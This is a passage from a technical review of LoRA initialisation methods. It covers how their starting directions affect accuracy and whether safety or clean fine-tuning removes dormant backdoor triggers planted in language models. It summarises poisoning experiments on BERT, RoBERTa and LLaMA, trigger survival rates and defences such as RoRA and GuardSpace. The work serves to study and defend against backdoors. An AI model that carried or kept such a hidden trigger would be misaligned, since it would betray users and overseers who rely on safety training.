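Data-aligned starts often score higher than random ones, but the learning rate explains much of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests on five language-understanding tasks, T5-Base averaged 82.1 with standard LoRA, 87.8 with LoRA-GA and 87.9 with full fine-tuning. Nearly all of LoRA-GA's gain over standard LoRA came from the two smallest datasets. It raised the score from 68.4 to 85.3 on MRPC, which has 3,700 examples, but only from 85.3 to 85.7 on MNLI, which has 393,000.

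Zheng and Proutière repeated these tasks with T5-Base and chose each method's learning rate by searching six values. Their version of LoRA with a random $A$ averaged 87.0, the same as LoRA-GA. LoRA-One averaged 87.4, and the two versions of CG-LoRA averaged 87.4 and 87.5. They scored the model's answers slightly differently from Wang and colleagues, but this is unlikely to account for the whole change from Wang and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues mention evidence that standard LoRA does much better at larger learning rates.

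With RoBERTa-base, the better version of CG-LoRA averaged 86.6, against 84.9 for LoRA-One and 83.0 for LoRA-GA. Zheng and Proutière suggest that the first gradients are noisy in this model because its final classification layer starts at random values. Starting values computed from those gradients would also be noisy. One version of CG-LoRA begins from the original weights and the other from shifted weights, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which, so comparing them is not very informative.

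Starting A from gradient directions helps larger models less than the first results suggested. Wang and colleagues report that LoRA-GA improved Llama 2-7B's score on the GSM8K word problems by 11.5 points over standard LoRA. In a similar test by Zhang, Chu and colleagues, the random start scored 53.1, LoRA-One 53.7 and LoRA-DA 55.0. All methods in this test used the same learning rate, which was higher than full fine-tuning typically uses. Tuning the rate for each method might change the order.

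EVA had the highest average score on common-sense questions for all five language models that Paischer and colleagues tested, including 94.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. But EVA also moves rank from other layers to those whose activations vary in more directions, so these scores reflect both the starting directions and a different distribution of trainable parameters.

Freezing $A$ gives a more direct test of the starting directions, because training can't correct a bad choice. With a frozen $A$ at rank 8, LoRA-DA scored 49.4 on GSM8K and a random start scored 41.5. Good directions help here, although LoRA-DA also starts with a better $B$. The result also qualifies the earlier finding, mostly from easier tasks or higher ranks, that freezing a random $A$ lowers accuracy only slightly.

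*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* measures how much of the difference between the classes' average activations lies within the $r$ input directions the adapter starts with. At rank 8 in BERT-base, a random subspace captures on average $8/768 \approx 0.010$ of this difference. The main directions of the activations at the position BERT uses for classification capture up to 0.84 in the best-aligned task.

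The paper's method, PivotLoRA, uses those directions as the rows of $A$ and starts $B$ at zero. After three epochs, it replaces the rows of $A$ with an orthonormal basis of the same space, which keeps the weight updates confined under plain gradient descent.

The main test covered six classification tasks with 16 to 256 training examples. PivotLoRA beat standard LoRA in 29 of 30 combinations of task and training-set size. Across seven tasks with 64 examples each, its gain closely followed the share of class signal captured, with a correlation of 0.93. The advantage faded as the data grew:

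| BERT-base training set | Average gain over standard LoRA, in points | Combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 64 examples | 6.9 | 18 of 18 |
| 128 or 256 examples | 3.2 | 11 of 12 |
| Full dataset | 0.4 | 3 of 6 |

Llama models followed the same pattern in classification, gaining an average of 3.8 points at 64 examples and 0.4 at 256. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B trained on 128 examples reached 33.2% with PivotLoRA and 28.7% with standard LoRA.

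It is less clear how much of this comes from the directions alone. PivotLoRA normally gives $B$ a learning rate averaging 16 times that of $A$ in the classification tests. A control used the same learning rates with a random $A$. On news classification with 64 examples, the random directions scored 0.444 and the activation directions 0.751, without the later replacement step. But the random $A$ in this code was also about 70 times larger, so overly large steps may have lowered its score. At this training-set size, the published data-aligned starts EVA, LoRA-GA and LoRA-One each averaged about 0.43, against 0.488 for standard LoRA. So drawing directions from the data doesn't guarantee an advantage even when examples are scarce.

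### Safety fine-tuning without the trigger

In safety fine-tuning, a data-aligned start may help the adapter learn the supplied examples more efficiently, but it removes the default start's random overlap with triggers absent from those examples. Under plain gradient descent, the layer's response to the off-span part $v$ of such a trigger does not change at all.

This follows from the algebra for each layer. We are only inferring that it makes a dormant behaviour more likely to survive, because the studies of these starting values measured task scores and training speed, not whether such behaviours survived. The inference also assumes that the random response to $v$ under the default starting values would have damaged the behaviour.

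PivotLoRA's GSM8K and StrategyQA runs suggest that a default adapter may have little random contact to lose. In those runs, $A$ grew about sixfold before the replacement step and concentrated on roughly two of its eight directions. If a default adapter for the same 4,096-wide model learned equally strong directions, its response to them would be about 16 times its typical random response. The off-span change would then be about 2% of the trained effect, compared with 35% for a frozen random $A$ at rank 8. This estimate is rough because it comes from short runs on 128 examples, and adapters trained with a lower learning rate may keep much more of the random part.

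A data-aligned start could also weaken the behaviour more than the default does, by acting on the part of the input other than the trigger. If the adapter learns to refuse harmful requests in fewer steps, then after a fixed number of steps it pushes the model more strongly towards refusal whenever the request itself resembles the safety data. This advantage may disappear with a large safety dataset, as it did for PivotLoRA on full datasets.

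The choice between data-aligned methods matters most when the trigger appears only faintly in the safety data. EVA starts with almost no response to the trigger's direction, whereas a full curvature correction can make that direction one of the adapter's main inputs. The stronger response would help only if the errors on the safety data happened to produce updates that counter the dormant behaviour. Otherwise, it would make the adapter more sensitive to the trigger without favouring a safe answer.

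A developer who suspects a particular trigger might try to make the update reach it by adding its direction to $A$ as a separate row. This wouldn't work if the direction is orthogonal to all the training inputs, because they would produce zero in that row, and the matching column of $B$ would receive no gradient and stay at zero. With a random $A$, the update reaches the trigger only because each row mixes the trigger direction with directions that are in the data. To train a response to the trigger itself, the developer would need examples that include it.

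As with the zero-A start, Adam weakens the confinement. In the earlier single-input example with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a rank-1 EVA adapter would have an off-span change of about 0.4% of the trained effect after 100 steps, compared with 1.2% for full fine-tuning. The change is smaller because $A$ already responds strongly to the data at the start, so Adam's updates add relatively little.

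Freezing the data-aligned $A$ removes the leak completely. Only $B$ then changes, and $sB_tA_0v$ is zero whichever optimiser trains $B$. An EVA adapter with $A$ frozen therefore confines weight updates to the training data more strictly than full fine-tuning with Adam does. However, LoRA-DA scores lower on GSM8K when $A$ is frozen, which suggests that freezing it reduces accuracy somewhat.

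## Building A from the pretrained weights or from a null space

A developer can also choose the starting rows of $A$ without looking at the fine-tuning data. Some methods take them from the pretrained weight matrix. Others run the model on sample text that represents abilities worth keeping, and start $A$ in directions that the sample barely uses. Either way, the update can leave the data span because the starting rows need not lie in it. The pretrained weights or the sample text, rather than random initialization, determine where the update goes.

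### PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA

Write the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix as

$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iw_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

For each term $\sigma_i u_i w_i^\top$ in the singular value decomposition of $W_0$, the layer measures how much of $w_i$ the input contains, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) builds the adapter from the $r$ largest terms. The rows of $A$ are $\sqrt{\sigma_i}\,w_i^\top$ and the columns of $B$ are $\sqrt{\sigma_i}\,u_i$, so $BA$ starts as the sum of those terms. The rest of $W_0$ is frozen, and because the two parts initially add up to $W_0$, the model starts with its original outputs.

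In *MiLoRA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) do the same with the $r$ smallest terms. They argue that the large terms hold the model's important knowledge and the small ones hold noise or rare information, so training the small ones should do less damage.

*OLoRA* (Büyükakyüz, 2024) uses a different factorisation, $W_0 = QR$, where $Q$ has orthonormal columns and $R$ has zeros below its diagonal. The first $r$ columns of $Q$ become $B$, and the first $r$ rows of $R$ become $A$. The columns of $Q$ are not, in general, the left singular vectors of $W_0$, although the paper describes them that way. The factorisation works through the columns of $W_0$ in order, so $B$ spans the layer's responses to its first $r$ input coordinates. The order of the input coordinates is usually arbitrary, and reordering them would change the adapter's starting values without changing the model.

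By the off-span rule, the response along an off-span direction $v$ changes by $s(B_t - B_0)A_0v$. In all three methods, $A_0v$ depends on $v$ only through $W_0v$, the layer's original response. For example, OLoRA's $A_0$ is the first $r$ rows of $Q^\top W_0$. If $W_0v$ is zero, $A_0v$ is zero too, and training the adapter doesn't change the response along $v$. A trigger that works through this layer must produce a noticeable $W_0v$, so PiSSA is more likely than MiLoRA to change the layer's response to it. A trigger that lies entirely along MiLoRA's directions barely affects the layer's original output, although later layers could amplify the effect.

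Suppose $W_0$ multiplies its three input coordinates by 4, 1 and 2, and the inputs are the earlier vectors $x = (3,1,0)$ and $v = (1,-3,0)$. Rank-1 PiSSA and OLoRA adapters both start by reading only the first coordinate, which is 3 in $x$ and 1 in $v$. At first, what $B$ learns from $x$ therefore changes the response to $v$ a third as much as the response to $x$. A rank-1 MiLoRA adapter starts by reading only the second coordinate, which is 1 in $x$ and $-3$ in $v$, so the response to $v$ changes three times as much as the response to $x$, in the opposite direction.

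Because the pretrained weights determine $A_0v$, repeated runs on the same data affect $v$ in much the same way. The earlier symmetry argument, that training is equally likely to strengthen or weaken a dormant behaviour, therefore no longer applies.

One might hope that PiSSA could train a trigger's own component away. But suppose that $v$ is exactly one of the selected directions, $w_j$. With $s = 1$, equal learning rates and very small steps of plain gradient descent, $B^\top B - AA^\top$ stays constant, and it starts at zero. Column $j$ of $B$ therefore always has the same length as row $j$ of $A$. That row keeps its original part, $\sqrt{\sigma_j}\,v^\top$, and can gain only a part $p_j$ inside the data span. The frozen weights contribute nothing along $v$, so the length of the layer's whole response to $v$ is

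$$\sqrt{\sigma_j}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j + \|p_j\|^2} \;\ge\; \sigma_j .$$

Training without the trigger can rotate this response but can't shorten it. If $p_j$ grows to half the length of the row's original part, the response gets 12% longer. Rotation might still break the behaviour, and a real trigger is unlikely to match a single singular vector. This special case therefore doesn't show how PiSSA affects planted behaviours in general. The next section covers tests of PiSSA and OLoRA on poisoned classifiers.

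*QR-LoRA* (2025) restricts the update further. It fixes the directions from a QR factorisation and trains only one number, $\lambda_i$, for each. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th column of $Q$, the response to any input $z$ changes by

$$\sum_{i=1}^r \lambda_i\,q_i\,(q_i \cdot W_0z).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ rescales one component of the layer's existing response by the same factor for every input. If safety training dampens a component on ordinary requests, it also dampens that component of the response to the trigger, even when $v$ is outside the data span. This is a rare case in which training without the trigger could systematically weaken its effect, provided the behaviour relies on outputs that the safety data suppress.

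### How much the choice of directions matters

Meng and colleagues report that LLaMA 2-7B scored 53.1 on GSM8K with PiSSA, 42.3 with standard LoRA and 49.1 with full fine-tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues reproduced PiSSA's advantage over LoRA with PiSSA's training settings, which include a low learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but not with their own. The table gives the average score on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, at rank 128.

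| Training settings | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the PiSSA paper | 23.6 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| From the MiLoRA paper | 33.7 | 30.8 | 35.1 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*. PiSSA's large singular values give it large starting matrices, and larger matrices produce larger weight updates at the same learning rate. To test this, they replaced the singular vectors with fixed sine waves, scaled to a similar size, and reported equal or better results. If they are right, PiSSA should help most when the learning rate is too low for standard LoRA, as in the table's first row.

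Another comparison in the MiLoRA paper suggests that the choice of directions matters only moderately for accuracy. Adapters built from the smallest singular terms scored 64.0 on GSM8K, compared with 63.2 for randomly chosen terms and 60.7 for the largest. A developer may therefore be fairly free to choose directions based on what those directions protect.

The directions chosen at the start still shape the final update. Wang, Li and colleagues found that PiSSA's final weight changes aligned with the leading singular directions of the original weights and MiLoRA's with the trailing ones. They also measured forgetting by how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved from the original model's, and found a loss of 6.07 for PiSSA, 3.24 for LoRA and 2.54 for MiLoRA. PiSSA also had the lowest mathematics scores of the three in that setting, so learning more doesn't explain its greater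 forgetting. However, its updates were also larger, which might explain the forgetting just as well as their directions do.

### LoRA-Null

MiLoRA avoids directions that one layer's weights use strongly, while *LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids directions that the layer's input activations use. The published version, *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme to Preserve Pre-trained Knowledge* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), argues that activations are the better guide because they reflect the data and all earlier layers. Activations also concentrate in far fewer directions than the weights do, which leaves more room for an adapter that avoids those directions.

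LoRA-Null builds the starting values in four steps:

1. Run 256 questions from NQ Open, a collection of factual questions, through the model and record each layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$.
2. Decompose $X$ and keep the $r$ directions with the smallest singular values, as the columns of a matrix $N$. The sample barely uses these directions, so $N^\top X \approx 0$.
3. Restrict the weights to those directions by computing $W_0NN^\top$, and split the result into $B$ and $A$ in the same way as PiSSA.
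4. Subtract $BA$ from the frozen weights, so that the model starts with its original outputs.

The rows of $A$ then lie in the approximate null space of the sampled activations, the directions that contribute almost nothing to them, so $A_0k \approx 0$ for a sampled activation $k$.

Version 1 trains both matrices. Under plain gradient descent,

$$A_tk = A_0k - \eta s\sum_{\tau<t}(B_\tau^\top\delta_\tau)(x_\tau \cdot k),$$

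so the adapter starts responding to $k$ wherever the fine-tuning inputs overlap with it. The start removes the random response to $k$ that a default adapter would have. But it fully protects $k$ only if $k$ is orthogonal to the fine-tuning data, and then full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent would leave the response to $k$ alone too.

Version 2 freezes $A$, so $(B_t - B_0)A_0k \approx 0$ for every sampled activation $k$, whatever the optimiser, dataset or number of steps. The same holds for linear combinations of the sampled activations. The protection carries through the network, because an unchanged output from one layer gives the next layer an unchanged input. However, it depends on how close $A_0k$ is to zero, and small errors can build up across layers. A higher rank forces $A$ to include directions that the sample uses more.

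The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on mathematics. Tang, Liu and colleagues took no samples from TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. Version 2 at rank 235 trains as many parameters as version 1 at rank 128.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| Standard LoRA, rank 128 | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
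| PiSSA, rank 128 | 43.7 | 2.3 | 51.7 |
| Frozen random A, rank 128 | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 |
| LoRA-Null version 1, rank 128 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null version 2, rank 128 | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 |
| LoRA-Null version 2, rank 235 | 51.2 | 9.7 | 45.0 |

Both versions kept more knowledge than the other methods in the table. At equal rank, version 2 kept slightly more than version 1 and learned less, as one would expect. Yet under version 2, the score on NQ Open, the source of the protected sample, fell by about half. The null space is only approximate, and 256 questions can't represent the whole collection. Also, only exact matches count as correct, so a change in the style of answers can look like lost knowledge. Such changes probably affect the scores, since full fine-tuning on instructions raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's NQ Open score from 7.8 to 15.4.

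The advantage is less consistent in newer models. After code training, LLaMA-3-8B scored 62.8 on TriviaQA with a frozen random $A$ and 61.8 with version 2 at the same rank. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 53.9 on the same test with version 1 and 55.5 with standard LoRA. But LLaMA-3-8B scored 40.4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the frozen random $A$ and 45.7 with version 2. Tang, Liu and colleagues used PiSSA's low learning rate throughout, which slows methods that start $B$ at zero, so the model with the frozen random $A$ may have forgotten less because it learned less code.

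### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use the same idea to protect a chat model's refusals while it learns an unrelated task. Their method, GuardSpace, records the activations that harmful prompts produce. It builds the adapter from the parts of the weights that contribute least to the model's response to those prompts. It also adds a fixed projector $P$, a matrix that removes every direction the harmful prompts use. The adapted layer computes

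$$y = (W' + BAP)\,z, \qquad W' = W_0 - B_0A_0P .$$

For a sampled harmful activation $h$, $Ph = 0$, so the adapter adds nothing whatever the values of $A$ and $B$. GuardSpace can therefore train $A$, as LoRA-Null's version 1 does, and still keep version 2's guarantee, even with Adam. The guarantee is exact only along directions completely absent from the sample. A few hundred prompts, like a fine-tuning dataset, may include at least a little of every direction, so the method probably needs a cut-off below which it treats a direction as absent.

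In the main tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues mixed 10% unsafe examples into the training data. The harmful score is the share of responses to new malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 2.4% before training, and the table gives its results after training on GSM8K.

| Method | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| GuardSpace's start without the projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
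| Projector with a zero-product start | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

GuardSpace's starting values alone barely protect the refusals, and nearly all the protection comes from the projector. This is consistent with the algebra for LoRA-Null's version 1, because the unsafe training examples resemble the harmful prompts whose responses GuardSpace is meant to preserve.

The protection also depends on the size of the sample. A projector built from 120 harmful prompts gave a harmful score of 24.8%, while projectors built from more than about 220 gave scores between 4% and 6%. The test prompts were not in the sample, so a few hundred examples were enough to cover most of the directions that mattered for this kind of request.

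### A trigger missing from the sample

A null-space method protects the span of its sample, and a dormant trigger may lie outside it. Consider a layer with three inputs and these vectors:

- **Sampled knowledge:** $k = (1,0,0)$.
- **Safety-training input:** $x = (1,1,0)$, which overlaps with $k$.
- **Trigger direction:** $v = (0,0,1)$, which appears in neither the sample nor the training data.

The null space of $k$ is the plane of the second and third coordinates. A rank-1 adapter can use only one direction in that plane, say $A_0 = (0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)$. $A_0$ gives 0 for $k$, 0.8 for $x$ and 0.6 for $v$. If $A$ is frozen, every change that $B$ learns from $x$ also changes the response to $v$, by $0.6/0.8 = 75\%$ as much.

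The table compares the methods under plain gradient descent. For version 1, it shows the first step, assuming that $B_0$ has length 1 and points along the output error.

| Change in the response to | Full fine-tuning | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 with the trigger in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input $x$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knowledge $k$ | 50% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger $v$ | 0% | 18% | 75% | 0% |

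Full fine-tuning damages the knowledge and leaves the trigger unchanged, while version 2 does the opposite. If the sample includes the trigger, the only direction left is $(0,1,0)$, and version 2 preserves both the knowledge and the dormant behaviour.

In a wide layer, freezing $A$ in a null space could disturb an unsampled trigger more than a frozen random $A$ would. Let $x$ and $v$ have length 1, let $v$ lie entirely outside the sample's span, and let $f$ be the length of the part of $x$ outside it. The adapter can learn only from that part, so $B$ has to grow more to produce the same effect on $x$. If the rows of $A$ point in random directions within the null space, the typical change along $v$ is

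$$\frac{1}{f\sqrt r}$$

of the trained effect. At rank 128 with $f = 0.3$, this is 29%, compared with 9% for an ordinary frozen random $A$. LoRA-Null's directions aren't random, and a real trigger may have little strength along the few that it selects, so the actual change could be much smaller.

As with a random $A$, such a change would disturb the dormant behaviour without being aimed at removing it. In the example, replacing $A_0$ with $(0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6)$ protects $k$ equally well and has the same effect on $x$, but reverses the change along $v$.

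I think a null-space start is more likely to preserve a typical dormant behaviour than to remove it. LoRA-Null's protection extended from NQ Open to TriviaQA, and GuardSpace's extended to new malicious prompts. A trigger made of common words therefore probably lies mostly within the protected span. The rest of a triggered request is ordinary text, so protecting ordinary text also limits what safety training can change there. Safety training may have more effect on a trigger made of strange characters or rare words.

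Neither paper's experiments used triggers. A direct test would plant a behaviour, apply LoRA-Null's version 2 with and without triggered prompts in the sample, and compare the attack success rates after equally successful safety training. If the rate fell only when the sample excluded the triggered prompts, that would be good evidence that changes outside the data span can break a dormant behaviour.

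## Clean fine-tuning of poisoned classifiers

Luong and Chen fine-tuned backdoored text classifiers on clean data, using several kinds of adapter, and counted how often the trigger still worked. They measured planted behaviours directly, which the studies of starting values did not, although starting values weren't their main interest.

### The experiment

Luong and Chen poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA by training each model on data that included 1,500 examples containing the trigger, all from one class, so the model learned to link the trigger to that class. These examples came from a related dataset, not the one later used for clean fine-tuning. For instance, they poisoned models with long film reviews and then fine-tuned them on SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts labelled positive or negative. Before clean fine-tuning, the trigger worked on more than 95% of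 inputs.

One trigger was a rare word and the other an ordinary sentence. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on SST-2 after clean fine-tuning. PiSSA and OLoRA build $A$ from the pretrained weights. DoRA initializes $A$ randomly, as LoRA does, but also trains a separate magnitude for the weights.

| Method | Rare word, BERT | Rare word, RoBERTa | Rare word, LLaMA | Sentence, BERT | Sentence, RoBERTa | Sentence, LLaMA |
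|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.63 | 13.75 | 33.66 | 68.24 | 9.35 | 14.19 |
| LoRA | 99.70 | 99.74 | 100 | 100 | 87.09 | 100 |
| PiSSA | 42.57 | 84.82 | 98.68 | 99.89 | 97.25 | 100 |
| OLoRA | 35.09 | 71.84 | 91.97 | 100 | 97.69 | 100 |
| DoRA | 56.11 | 66.23 | 99.67 | 100 | 99.34 | 100 |

Full fine-tuning removed much of the behaviour in most of these cases, and LoRA removed almost none. PiSSA and OLoRA removed more than LoRA when the trigger was the rare word, especially in BERT, but had little effect when it was the sentence. Clean accuracy for BERT with the rare word was between 91% and 93% for all five methods, so the lower success rates don't come from broken classifiers.

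Luong and Chen also tested product reviews (CR) and judgements of whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). Across all 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, the backdoor's success rate was higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in 15 and equal, at 100%, in three. But full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. On CoLA, the trigger still worked on at least 98% of inputs in every model.

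Luong and Chen copied the table's figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) and ran PiSSA, OLoRA and DoRA themselves. They report only the best result from their repeated runs, without the number of runs or the spread. For these three methods they used a software library's default settings, which may differ from those used for LoRA in rank, scale or dropout.

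Zhao and colleagues' text and table differ slightly for LLaMA with the rare word. The table implies a gap between clean accuracy and attack success rate of 58.54 points for full fine-tuning and −4.06 for LoRA, while the text gives 56.95 and −5.62. The figures in the text match a different experiment of theirs, in which the attacker had access to the target dataset itself.

In that other experiment, the effect of full fine-tuning depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. With the sentence trigger in LLaMA, the attack's success rate on SST-2 after full fine-tuning was 14.19% when the poisoned data came from a related dataset and 99.67% when it came from the target dataset. After LoRA fine-tuning, it was 100% in both cases.

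### How strong an update would have to be

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, rejecting the common explanation that its rank is too low. They derive a scale at which an update would be strong enough to override the trigger.

The derivation treats the model as a single linear classifier whose inputs have length 1. Let $x$ be an ordinary input and $x_{\text{trig}}$ the same input with the trigger. Let $q$ be a vector with 1 at the correct label, −1 at the attacker's label and 0 elsewhere, so that the correct label beats the attacker's when the product of $q$ and the output is positive. On the triggered input, this margin is

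$$q\cdot W_0x_{\text{trig}} + s\,q\cdot BAx + s\,q\cdot BA(x_{\text{trig}}-x).$$

The first term is the backdoor, the second is what the adapter learned for ordinary inputs, and the third is the adapter's response to the trigger itself. The threshold depends on the following quantities:

- $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest singular values of $W_0$ and $BA$, the most that each matrix can stretch an input.
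- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor's push towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of the largest push that $W_0$ could give.
- $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is the least that $BA$ pushes ordinary inputs towards the correct label, as a fraction of its own largest possible push.
- $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is the most that the trigger can change the adapter's push in either direction, on the same scale.
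- $\rho_{\text{eff}} = \rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}$ is the push towards the correct label that remains in the worst case.

If $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is positive, the correct label wins whenever $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose $\rho_{\text{bd}} = 0.5$, $\rho_{\text{cl}} = 0.35$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}} = 0.1$, and the pretrained matrix's largest singular value is 20 times the adapter's. Then $\rho_{\text{eff}} = 0.25$ and $s^* = (0.5/0.25)\times 20 = 40$. The BERT and RoBERTa adapters used $\alpha = 16$ and rank 8, so $s$ was only 2.

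The published proof contains a slip, because it assumes that the backdoor's push is at least $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ but then needs it to be at most $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. The formula is correct if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the exact strength of the push. If that strength is unknown, one can set $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to its maximum of 1, which raises the threshold in the example to 80. The scale $s^*$ is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work because the derivation assumes the least favourable response to the trigger.

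In a default adapter, the third term of the margin includes the random response to off-span directions. The bound counts this response as harmful, but it is as likely to help as to hurt. In the example, a random response of 0.1 is 29% as large as the trained effect, similar to the earlier estimate for a frozen random $A$ at rank 16. It lowers the required scale to $0.5\times20/0.45 \approx 22$ if it helps and raises it to 40 if it hurts. Both scales are far above 2. If Luong and Chen are right that LoRA's updates are weak, the random response is too small to determine whether the backdoor survives.

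Their measurements support the claim about strength. In every layer they examined in BERT and RoBERTa, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the pretrained matrix. The evidence on direction is weaker. They compared the adapter's leading singular vector with the 32 leading ones of the pretrained matrix. The highest cosine similarity was low but not zero, which they treat as a possible overlap with the trigger. But in 1,024 dimensions, the largest of 32 cosines between random vectors averages about 0.07, so a small non-zero value may be due to chance.

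They also suggest that the adapter learns little because the poisoned models already do well on the target task. This fits BERT and RoBERTa, which classified between 75% and 89% of clean inputs correctly before fine-tuning, but not LLaMA on SST-2. LoRA raised LLaMA's accuracy there from 51%, about the level of guessing, to 96%, and the rare word still triggered the backdoor every time.

### Rescaling the update, and RoRA

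To test the threshold, Luong and Chen multiplied a trained LLaMA adapter by increasing values of $s$. The rare word's success rate on SST-2 stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. At $s = 128$, clean accuracy had fallen too. This is the pattern the theory predicts, but it doesn't show which part of the update overrides the backdoor, because rescaling enlarges the adapter's response to the ordinary part of the input and its random response to the trigger by the same factor. Repeating the test with several random starts would help separate the two, since a drop caused by the random response should occur at very different scales for different starts.

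Their own method, RoRA (Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation), changes LoRA in three ways:

- During training, it randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights, so the adapter has to learn more of the task itself.
- It adds a penalty, $\lambda\left(\|U^\top B\|_F^2 + \|AV\|_F^2\right)$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are singular vectors of $W_0$. This should keep the adapter away from directions that the poisoned weights use.
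- After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the pretrained matrix.

On SST-2, RoRA lowered the rare-word trigger's success rate to 7.48% in BERT, 6.49% in RoBERTa and 2.31% in LLaMA. A classifier with no backdoor also misclassifies some inputs, so rates this low may be close to the ordinary error rate. For the sentence trigger, the rates were 10.45%, 17.05% and 11.88%. RoRA worked less well on CoLA, where the sentence trigger still succeeded on 60.06% of inputs in BERT and 74.90% in RoBERTa.

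Dropout seems to account for much of the reduction in attack success. With the sentence trigger in LLaMA, dropout alone brought the success rate down to 12.76%, while the penalty alone left it at 98.35%. With the rare word in RoBERTa, each was effective alone, bringing the rate to 10.34% and 13.42% respectively. Luong and Chen did not test the final rescaling without the other two changes. The dropout rate also has to be chosen carefully, since halving it to 5% left the rare word working on 54.13% of inputs in LLaMA. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't detect this failure by measuring attack success.

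The penalty could shrink the adapter's random starting values. If $W_0$ is a square matrix of full rank and $U$ and $V$ contain all its singular vectors, multiplying by them doesn't change the norm of $A$ or $B$. The formula then reduces to $\lambda(\|B\|_F^2 + \|A\|_F^2)$, which shrinks the adapter in every direction. At width 1,024, the entries of a default $A$ start with a standard deviation of about 0.018. With a learning rate of 0.0002, Adam could bring a typical entry close to zero in about a hundred steps if the task's gradients don't counteract the penalty. In that case, RoRA forgets the trigger after losing most of its random off-span response, so this response can't be the main cause of the forgetting. If the code uses only the leading singular vectors, as the comparison of directions did, more of the random start would remain.

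RoRA also worked better with LoRA's random start than with the weight-derived ones. Luong and Chen combined it with each start in eight tests, using RoBERTa and LLaMA with both triggers on SST-2 and CR. The random start gave a lower attack success rate than PiSSA in all eight tests and than OLoRA in six, with one tie. For LLaMA on CR with the sentence trigger, RoRA reduced the rate to 10.19% with the random start but only to 94.39% with PiSSA. PiSSA may conflict with the penalty, which pushes the adapter out of the leading singular directions of the weights, where PiSSA starts it.

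A low success rate doesn't prove that a behaviour is gone. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports reactivation of 91.7% to 97.2% after one epoch for a different defence, which projects suspected directions out of the weights. Luong and Chen did not test whether further training brings back the behaviours that RoRA suppressed.

### Did random contact with the trigger help?

Across the 18 combinations, default LoRA never removed a dormant behaviour that full fine-tuning kept. It should have removed some if random changes along off-span directions often broke such behaviours. Zhao and colleagues also tried prompt-tuning, which gives a more direct comparison because it trains a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged. With the rare word on SST-2, the success rate after prompt-tuning was 98.78% in BERT and 100% in RoBERTa and LLaMA, almost the same as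 after LoRA. The random part of LoRA's update had no visible effect compared with not updating the weights at all.

The effect could still be too small for these tests to detect, because a random disturbance can reduce a strong backdoor's margin without changing any predictions. The margin would be a more sensitive measure than the success rate.

Full fine-tuning's better results also need an explanation, since the simple version of the span argument implies that it should leave an absent trigger unchanged. The table of word vectors does behave this way. It is a linear layer whose input has a single 1 at the position of the current word, so if a word never appears in the fine-tuning data, its row has a gradient of exactly zero, and Adam's step is zero as well. The rare word's vector therefore stays fixed, apart from slight weight decay. The forgetting must happen in later layers, where the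 activations for a rare word mix with those of the surrounding text, or through changes in how the model handles the ordinary part of the input.

The results for different triggers give some support to this explanation. The sentence trigger consists of common words, so it probably shares more directions with clean reviews than the rare word does, and full fine-tuning removed it more effectively in all six comparisons on SST-2 and CR. Zhao and colleagues also tested a particular sentence structure as a trigger, and after LoRA it still worked on only 71% to 79% of SST-2 inputs. They suggest that the clean training data may contain the same structure. In BERT on CoLA, this trigger worked on 16.45% of inputs after LoRA, compared with 23.99% after full fine-tuning. These results suggest that overlap between the trigger and the training data matters more than random contact outside it.

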